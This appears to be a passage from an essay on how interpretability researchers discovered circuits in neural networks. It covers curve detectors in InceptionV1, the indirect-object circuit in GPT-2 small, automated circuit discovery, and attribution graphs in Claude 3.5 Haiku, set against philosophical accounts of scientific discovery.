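Between 2018 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI catalogued hundreds of neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 and used the catalogue to work out how the neurons fit together. Their approach was almost the opposite of that of the biochemists who hunted for X, who knew what kind of compound they wanted before they had seen any sign of it.

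InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer. Each neuron covers a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same neuron at every position to produce a map of where a pattern occurs. Training rewarded the network only for naming what was in a photograph, such as a breed of dog, not for detecting curves. The curve circuit explains why certain neurons respond as they do several steps before the final answer, so it is only one module in the mechanism of classification.

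### Sorting neurons into families

In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the work into two steps, first understanding the neurons and then the weights that connect them. He called these steps "not at all easy". Weights in the first layer act directly on pixels, so a researcher can look at them and see an edge or a patch of colour. A weight deeper in the network links two neurons, so it means little until a researcher knows what both neurons respond to.

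The team mainly used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image until it makes a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. They compared the resulting image with the photographs that made the neuron fire most strongly. They also used the synthetic images to label neurons, because a picture of a curve is easier to remember than "3b:379".

In mid-2018 Olah noticed that the curve neurons formed a family, a group of neurons in one layer that respond to small variations of the same thing. Layer 3b has ten curve neurons, each tuned to a different orientation of a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels. The team then sorted the first five layers into families, though they regarded many of the groupings as categories of convenience. By 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of those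 in the early layers.

None of Darden's three strategies covers this cataloguing. Modular subassembly comes closest, but it assumes that a scientist already has a stock of known parts, and the team was still compiling one.

### Following the weights back

In a convolutional network, a neuron's activity is a weighted sum of activity in the layer before:

z(p) = b + Σᵢ Σ_d wᵢ(d) · hᵢ(p + d)

Here p is a position in the image, hᵢ(p + d) is the activity of earlier neuron i at an offset d from p, wᵢ(d) is the weight for that offset, and b is a constant. The neuron outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Each term is the contribution of one earlier neuron at one place, so researchers can calculate where a neuron's activity came from.

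In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed these weights between an early curve detector and a full one with the same orientation. The weights form a five-by-five grid, strongly positive along an arc and slightly negative or zero around it. The full detector therefore responds when short curves line up along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they suppress the full detector. The grid is slightly simplified, because the real connection passes through an intermediate step where the team ignored one nonlinearity. They also left many small weights unexplained.

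The rest of the circuit has a similar structure. Gabor filters, which respond to edges, feed into rough line detectors. These feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which together feed into the full curve detectors. The whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

Kästner and Crook describe this as a search that began with the curve detectors and followed their connections back, layer by layer, to the input. "Backward chaining" is a fair name for the direction of the search, but the reasoning was easier than the biochemists'. Zamecnik's group had to infer an intermediate they had never seen, whereas Olah's team had a complete list of the earlier neurons and the exact strength of every connection. Olah's team still had to infer the activity, by recognising an arc of positive weights as a way of assembling a curve.

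The author notes to *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team's later article on how the circuit works, credit Olah with the earliest idea of how lines and edges build curves, and Cammarata with working out the details by studying neuron families throughout the early layers. The notes don't show whether Cammarata started from the curves or from the edges, so the team may not have simply worked backward from the curves.

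The team also traced connections forward from the curve detectors. Neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature all take input from the curve detectors, as one would expect if those detectors respond to curves. This tracing runs in the same direction as forward chaining, but the team used it to check a hypothesis they already had.

### Did neuroscience guide the search?

The progression from edges to lines to curves resembles a schema from visual neuroscience, in which simple detectors combine into more complex ones. This schema was already available to researchers. Olah and colleagues note that standard descriptions of deep learning already presented networks as hierarchies of features. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the series, says that researchers had already found curve detectors in the animal visual cortex and that it is easy to imagine how they could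 be built from edges.

Whether the schema guided the search is less clear. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) explain that they chose curves partly to persuade sceptics, since curves are only a modest step beyond the edge filters that everyone accepts. They also recall that they understood the basics of the family at first glance and expected to need a week for the rest, but it took months. This quick recognition suggests that they already had the idea in mind. But Olah and colleagues say they expected the connections between neurons to be "quite messy", which would be odd if they were filling in a known schema.

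Neuroscience had a clearer influence on the tests. The team based their drawn-curve experiments on studies of curve-detecting neurons in the brain. They also thank Brian Wandell, a neuroscientist, for pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and the importance of families, but Olah had noticed the curve family the year before. Someone with the knowledge of the time could have found the circuit by schema instantiation, but the evidence of what happened better supports the weaker claim that the schema made the circuit easy to recognise once the team was looking at it.

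The catalogue also included neurons that researchers would not have predicted from the schema. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and coarse texture on the other, which often happens where an object meets a blurred background. They confused the team at first. A search for only edges, lines and curves could easily have missed them, much as the biochemists' reaction schema left out RNA. The curve detectors themselves also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, a property that the schema leaves out. The team had several explanations for this but did not favour any of them.

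### Photographs and drawn curves

The team tested neuron 3b:379 in the most detail. Many of the photographs that excite it most strongly contain clocks, so it might detect clocks, or a handful of round objects, rather than curves in general.

Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. He sorted them into curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing orientation, and images with no curve. The labels matched the neuron's activity well. Strong responses came from curves at the right orientation, weak ones from imperfect curves, and strongly negative values from opposing curves.

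However, the sample included equal numbers of images from each level of activity, even though the neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. When the team corrected for this, most of the images that counted as curves were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. They preferred a measure that gives more weight to stronger activity, and on that measure curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output.

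The drawn curves are better evidence because they appear on a blank background, without a clock or other object that might excite the neuron. Some drawings raised its activity to 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and fill made little difference. Sharp angles excited the neuron less than curves did, and its response grew as the team rounded the corners. Its sensitivity was uneven, though, and barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift its activity by several standard deviations.

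Kästner and Crook think the drawn images rule out the hypothesis that the neurons detect particular objects. They present the case as a model of good practice, in which researchers combine several kinds of evidence because any one visualization leaves room for confirmation bias. They also say that the team made the workings of the first five layers intelligible, although Olah himself estimated that about a fifth of the early neurons remained unexplained.

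### A circuit written by hand

The team then tried to build the circuit themselves. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network without any training, setting hundreds of neurons over five layers and ending with curve detectors. They showed both networks drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, and the artificial neurons responded approximately as the originals did.

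Darden ends her paper on discovery strategies by comparing an engineer designing a mechanism with a scientist discovering one that already works in nature. The engineer needs an overall framework, reuses modules from earlier designs, and works forward from the start or backward from the end. The neighbouring parts limit what could fit at each stage. Darden suggests that because people know a good deal about building mechanisms, they can use this knowledge to understand discovery.

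The same people discovered the curve circuit and then built a copy of it. Building the copy was mainly useful as a check for gaps in their explanation. A written explanation can skip over a stage with a phrase like "lines combine into curves", but a program must specify every weight, so any missing stage would have to be filled in before the copy could work.

An engineer can use any design that works, but a scientist has to find the one that nature or training produced. A working copy shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. Racker's artificial bubbles also showed sufficiency, but he built them from biological parts, whereas the team built its copy from a description. Kästner and Crook conclude that the team "really had recomposed" the circuit. It would be safer to say that the team recomposed its account of the circuit, and that the account was good enough to produce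 similar behaviour. The copy is more convincing because the team took its structure from InceptionV1's weights.

Editing the original network tests a claim about it more directly. In another circuit, which recognises animal heads, the team removed a neuron that detects heads and necks facing right. InceptionV1 then misclassified animals that faced right.

### How far to trust the pictures

Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because the program added everything in the picture to make the neuron fire more. Robert Geirhos and colleagues have objected that such pictures can mislead. An optimized image looks unlike any photograph, and a neuron could respond to the two for different reasons. In principle, a network could also process the two kinds of image along different routes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN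 Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), which Geirhos co-wrote, examines how much people can learn from such pictures about what causes a neuron to respond.

*Curve Detectors* raises a similar concern that a neuron's most extreme responses may not represent its usual behaviour. The tests with hand-labelled photographs, drawn curves and the hand-built copy help address this because they measure the neuron's responses to images that no program had optimized.

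Some of the other evidence still depends on feature visualization. When Cammarata's labels didn't match the neuron's responses, the team made pictures of what had excited the neuron and found faint curves that he had missed. He had also looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. The team suggested that the neuron was a "superhuman curve detector", but they had made the pictures by feature visualization, so the pictures can't independently settle whether his labels or the neuron's responses were correct. The team's reading of the weights also relies on feature visualization, which they used to decide what the earlier neurons detect.

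A later study, *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), examined which parts of photographs excite and inhibit 3b:379. It confirmed that curves at opposing orientations inhibit the neuron. In some photographs, excitation and inhibition came from different regions and were easy to interpret, but in others they came from the same region and were harder to interpret.

The other tests answer most of the objection for the ten curve neurons. The objection is stronger for the thousands of neurons that were studied less closely. The team considered a visualization, together with a set of photographs that strongly activate a neuron, to be good evidence of what the neuron does, but both mainly show its strongest responses.

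### Recurring motifs and missing curves

Olah and colleagues borrowed the term "circuit motif" from systems biology for a recurring pattern of connections. One motif is equivariance. In the curve circuit, the weights rotate with the detector's orientation, so a researcher who understands one curve detector can predict much about the other nine. In a second motif, "unioning over cases", the network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. A third motif is superposition, in which the network spreads one feature over neurons that mainly detect other things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons, many of them dog detectors.

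Modular subassembly needs motifs like these, but they must recur in other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other convolutional networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but called their evidence for recurrence "anecdotal". *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reported a similar circuit in a transformer that processes images. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, lines combine into a curve detector, and lines and curves form a detector for more complex curves. The similarity is striking because the two kinds of network work so differently. But the researchers already had the InceptionV1 circuits to compare theirs with, and stages with the same label may still compute differently.

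The original family of curve detectors was also incomplete. The ten neurons in layer 3b are supposed to cover every orientation, but their coverage has two wide gaps. The team attributed these partly to other neurons that respond to curves at two orientations. Gorton (2024) re-examined the early layers with sparse autoencoders, which can identify features spread across many neurons, and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in orientation. Olah and colleagues had allowed for such features in principle, but they usually studied one neuron at a time. The missing detectors fitted the edge-to-curve schema, but the team overlooked them because in practice it treated single neurons as the parts of the network.

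## Working backward from the output: the indirect object circuit in GPT-2

The curve team could read most of its circuit directly from InceptionV1's weights. This is harder in a transformer, because where an attention head gets its information depends on the text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, relied on experiments instead. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They wanted to know how, given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it chooses the next word.

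The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The team generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference was 3.56. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for the same model, probably because it uses a stricter test than comparing the two names.

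Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it. The model could find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They therefore started with at least a rough idea of the algorithm, but not of which heads might carry it out.

### Path patching

When researchers patch a head's output in the ordinary way, the change can reach the answer directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to follow one connection at a time. It measures the effect of a sending head on a chosen receiver, either the model's final output or an input to a later head. It uses the original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

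1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sending head its output from the changed sentence. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record what the receiver would compute under these conditions.
4. Run the original sentence a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it run normally, and see how far the logit difference moves.

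Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks every route that passes through them. The MLP layers still run normally, so a "direct" connection can pass through them. The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large drop in the logit difference means the sender supplies the receiver with information the answer depends on.

### From the answer back to the repeated name

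The team started with the final output as the receiver and tested every head at the last word, "to". Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number) stood out as raising the score of "Mary" over "John". On average, they gave the indirect object an attention weight of 0.59. The team guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they calculated what each head would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these three the Name Mover Heads.

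The team next asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably holds little information about which name will be repeated. The team therefore focused on the query at "to" and used path patching to find the heads that affect it, which were four heads in layers 7 and 8. When the team patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The team named them S-Inhibition Heads, with S for "subject", because they normally reduce the Name Movers' attention to the subject.

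The S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to the second "John", and they pass on two kinds of information: the name itself and the position where it first appeared. The team separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences where one or both were wrong. The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The position information matters more than twice as much as the name information. When the team reversed both kinds of information, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model preferred "John".

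The S-Inhibition Heads pass on the position of the first "John" but barely attend to that token, so an earlier head must have moved the information to the second "John", where they could read it. Using path patching, the team found four heads that do this. Two of them, which the team called Duplicate Token Heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend to "went", the word after the first "John".

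The team recognised this second pattern from earlier research on induction heads, which work together with a head that records, at each word, which word came before it. They looked for these previous-word heads and found two. Induction heads were known for predicting the next word of a repeated sequence, but here they seemed to supply a position, and the team did not work out how.

To check where the position information came from, the researchers patched the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences where the position was wrong. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

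The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over if the Name Movers are missing |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Connect the second "John" to the first |
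| Induction | 4 | Make the same connection by way of "went" |
| Previous Token | 2 | Store information about "John" at "went" |

Three of these heads, one Duplicate Token Head and two Induction Heads, have attention patterns the team considered "fuzzy". The team found these three heads by tracing what affects the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads.

### Heads that the algorithm did not predict

The first path-patching experiment found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the right answer, although the simple rule for solving the task doesn't require them. Both attend to names much as the Name Movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. The team speculated that these Negative Name Mover Heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

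The Backup Name Mover Heads took longer to find. Most classes contained several similar heads, so the team wondered whether they had missed any Name Movers. They knocked out all three known Name Movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, other heads were now writing the answer. They kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class as the Backup Name Movers, using a cut-off they described as arbitrary. Four of the eight behaved much like ordinary Name Movers, and the others varied.

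Most of these heads contribute little until something else fails, so tracing backward through the intact model could not have revealed what they would do. As with soluble RNA, researchers made the discovery through a side experiment they ran for another reason.

### Faithful, minimal and incomplete

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, each time removing heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit.

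Faithfulness requires a small |F(M) − F(C)|, the difference between the model's score and the circuit's. The difference was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. A simpler circuit with half the heads, which left out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads, matched the model more closely, with a difference of only 0.1. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found all the parts.

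The completeness test addresses this. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds one has a perfectly faithful circuit. But if they remove that circuit from the model, the other one still works, while their own account predicts failure. For a complete circuit, the circuit and the model should continue to match after the researcher removes any set of heads K from both:

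|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.

There are far too many sets to test them all, so the team tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small mismatches. They then searched for larger mismatches by adding heads to K one at a time, and found some of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not identify what the circuit was missing.

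Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect the result at least sometimes. For each head, the team looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K gave a different result from removing K alone. Every head passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

The team left the MLP blocks in place throughout because it was mainly interested in how information moves between words. Removing any one block after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model could not do the task with attention heads alone.

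The team also used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence was about John, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4 per cent of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

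### Automating the search

Much of this work is repetitive, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues wrote a program to do it, which they describe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Arthur Conmy had also worked on the indirect object paper. The program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with every connection in the network and removes those that seem unimportant.

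ACDC begins at the output and works toward the input, from later layers to earlier ones. At each component it takes the incoming connections one by one and replaces what each carries with its value on a changed prompt. It then compares the model's predictions with those of the full network, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If G is the full network, H is what remains of it and H′ is H without the connection, ACDC removes the connection for good when

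KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. A component that has lost all its outgoing connections can no longer affect the result, so its incoming connections are removed too.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. One was the Greater-Than circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 belonged to the published circuit. It found all five of the circuit's component types, but only about a quarter of the 262 connections that Conmy and colleagues counted in it.

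On the indirect object task, with the threshold τ set to 0.0575, a run took eight minutes and found nine heads. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had reported, and together these heads could do the task. They included Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads but no Negative Name Movers. The paper is inconsistent about whether they included Previous Token Heads. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 found negative heads, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

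The results depended heavily on what ACDC measured. Conmy and colleagues compared its choices with the published circuits over a range of thresholds, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Task | Using KL divergence | Using the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Variable names in Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 |

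Two older pruning methods, adapted for the purpose, scored 0.823 and 0.789 on the indirect object task with KL divergence. The published circuits are an imperfect standard, since the people who found them may have missed some connections and included others that don't matter.

ACDC needs no schema, but the researcher's choice of measure can similarly cause it to miss parts of the circuit. When the measure was the logit difference, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold, because it was searching for parts that raise the right answer's score and these heads lower it.

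ACDC also has trouble with backups. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny network in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. When ACDC tested the first head, the output didn't change because the second still worked, so ACDC removed the first. The second head was then essential, so ACDC kept it. The resulting circuit was faithful but incomplete, and which head ACDC kept depended only on the order of testing.

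ACDC is also slow on large networks, because it has to run the model again for every connection. Later in 2023, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy reported better results from attribution patching applied to connections. It estimates the effect of replacing a value a with a′ as

(a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

where F is the measure of performance. One gradient calculation gives the last term for every connection at once. Conmy and colleagues describe this method as very effective, but no better than ACDC when either of two parts is enough. Other researchers first replace parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret and trace the circuit through those, an approach that Barez and colleagues treat separately in their survey. ACDC has therefore had more than one successor.

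### Tracing is closer to measurement

Biochemists could not observe the high-energy intermediate in protein synthesis, so they had to infer it. Wang and colleagues could instead find what came before the Name Movers by testing each earlier head to see which made a difference, since GPT-2 small has only 144 heads. The ACDC algorithm does this without any information about what a head can do, which shows that little of the tracing requires the kind of reasoning Darden describes.

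Wang and colleagues used that kind of reasoning in places. They looked at the Name Movers' queries because the key at "Mary" was unlikely to contain the necessary information. They also inferred that an earlier head must have carried the position of the first "John" to the second. Both inferences relied on knowing what attention heads can do, just as the biochemists relied on knowing what chemical bonds require. Biochemists lost two decades to a wrong guess about X, but Wang and colleagues could have recovered from a wrong guess quickly by patching the other inputs.

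The team searched for Previous Token Heads in a different way, closer to modular subassembly. They recognised a known type of component and used it to predict its partner. Recognising the module saved them work, but its usual function did not explain its role in this circuit.

Wang and colleagues say they found it "easiest" to start from the output and work back step by step. This is fairly good evidence that they searched for the circuit in that direction. It also suggests that they had tried other ways, which the paper does not describe.

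### What a head does and why it matters

Path patching shows that a head affects an answer through a particular connection, but not what the head is doing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is the operation it performs. Several roles can be consistent with the same experimental effect.

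Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience in which a zebra finch's singing suffers at once if researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but recovers after a while if they destroy the region permanently. The sudden loss also disrupts other regions downstream, so the immediate effect does not isolate what the silenced region does. Hu and colleagues compare this with self-repair in neural networks, where later components compensate for an ablated one. They recommend that researchers state what operation they think a component performs and predict which other quantities should and should not change when they disturb it. Wang and colleagues' copying test on the Name Movers was a test of this kind.

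Head 10.7 shows how the interpretation of a head's role can change while the original measurement remains valid. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the head on ordinary web text and concluded that it has little to do with names as such. If earlier parts of the model respond to "All's fair in love and" by predicting "love" again, head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for predicting it again, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

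In the indirect object task, the Name Movers predict a name that has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. Wang and colleagues correctly found that the head lowers the score of "Mary", but the term "Negative Name Mover" described its role too narrowly. Their idea that the head hedges the model's predictions may still be partly right. McDougall and colleagues found that the head makes the model less overconfident, but they were not sure whether that is why it forms.

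Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair. If researchers ablate the Name Movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they stop pulling the score down. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads work differently, attending more to a name when the Name Movers are no longer there to copy it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on general text in models of several sizes and families. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct word's logit with how much the logit falls when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without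 the head.

Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in the Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues note were trained without dropout. Some self-repair may be a side effect of how the model rescales the residual stream before calculating its final scores. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30 per cent of an ablated head's direct effect, though they warn that the figure is rough.

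They think self-repair is less damaging to circuit searches than one might fear. A search only has to establish whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Since self-repair is usually incomplete, the important ones still show up. It is more of a problem for borderline components and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly total, such as the indirect object task, with its 5 per cent drop.

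Rushing and Nanda also question the label "backup". On general text, they saw some of the Backup Name Movers moving names with nothing ablated. They suggest that an early layer may signal that a name needs to be moved, and that the first suitable head moves the name and cancels the signal, so a later head acts only if the signal is still there. In support of this, they found that the backup heads began to move names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. The explanation does not seem to extend to the whole circuit, since they saw no sign of self-repair for previous-token or induction heads.

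## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The indirect object circuit is made up of whole attention heads, and head 10.7 shows how hard it can be to describe what a whole head does. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published two papers that trace circuits through much smaller parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces attribution graphs, which show how features influenced each other as the model produced a particular word. An attribution graph covers only a single prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted one circuit for a whole task.

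### Replacing MLP blocks with features

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so they make poor parts for a circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored an alternative called a transcoder, a wide network trained to imitate an MLP block while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons.

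Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activities a(ℓ) and the imitated MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Training sets the W matrices, rewarding accurate imitation and penalising feature activity. JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

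The imitation is far from exact, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku. When the team replaced every MLP block in a smaller, 18-layer model with features, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time on a test that left out easy words.

To get closer to the original model, the team builds a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes that contain whatever the features failed to reproduce and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

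### Tracing back from a word

In the local replacement model, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is simple to calculate:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

A source's contribution to a target is a(s) × w(s→t), where a(s) is the source's activity and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. The contributions add up to the target's total input, so researchers can start from an output word, find what contributed to it, and repeat the calculation for each contributor.

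Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then label the remaining features and combine related ones by hand into "supernodes".

The tracing runs in the same direction as backward chaining, but as with path patching, researchers calculate most of what they would otherwise have to infer. They rely more on inference when they decide what the features represent.

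Finally, they test the graph on the original model by inhibiting or activating a supernode and checking whether other features and the output change as predicted. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers. Some of the agreement is guaranteed, because the team's intervention method makes certain direct effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

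### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a shortcut in the graph. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both lead to "say Austin" features. The shortcut consists of direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The team compares this arrangement to the coherent feedforward loop, a circuit motif from systems biology in which one part affects another both directly and through an intermediate.

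Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals.

The team then made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found "California" features in the corresponding position. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain why the model named California's capital. Some replacements, particularly places that are not US states, needed stronger activation.

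This search is fairly close to schema instantiation. The question supplies the roles of city, state and capital, and the researchers had to find features that fill them. Earlier studies had already reported multi-step reasoning in language models. But the graph also contained the shortcut, which the schema lacked, and late features that lower the score of "Austin" when the model is likely to output it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like these regulate confidence, which resembles one explanation of the negative heads in GPT-2.

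### Grouping features by hand

Supernodes make the graphs readable, but which features a researcher groups together depends on what they think the prompt requires. In a graph for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the initial "D" mattered. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas, a narrower concept than its group's label.

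A more doubtful case comes from a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The team included such features if some part of what they respond to was relevant to the prompt. This is a sensible way to handle features with several meanings, but it also lets researchers choose features to fit a role they already know.

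Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. The labels could still be wrong, because intervening on a whole group can confirm its overall effect even if some members do something else.

Addition allowed an unusually clear check of feature labels, because the team could record a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabelled many features by looking only at examples of text. For example, they had labelled one feature as a detector of sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The label was plausible because those sums do end in 5, but it described the result instead of the operation. Most concepts have no complete list of cases to check, so similar mistakes could go unnoticed elsewhere.

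Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that interpretability researchers tend to focus more on whether an explanation is understandable than on whether it is faithful.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected Haiku to improvise most of the line and then choose a last word that both rhymed and made sense. They therefore expected the graph to have parallel paths, one for rhyme and one for meaning, that met near the end.

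"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces "rabbit", the last word of the second line, back to important features at the newline token, before that line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word.

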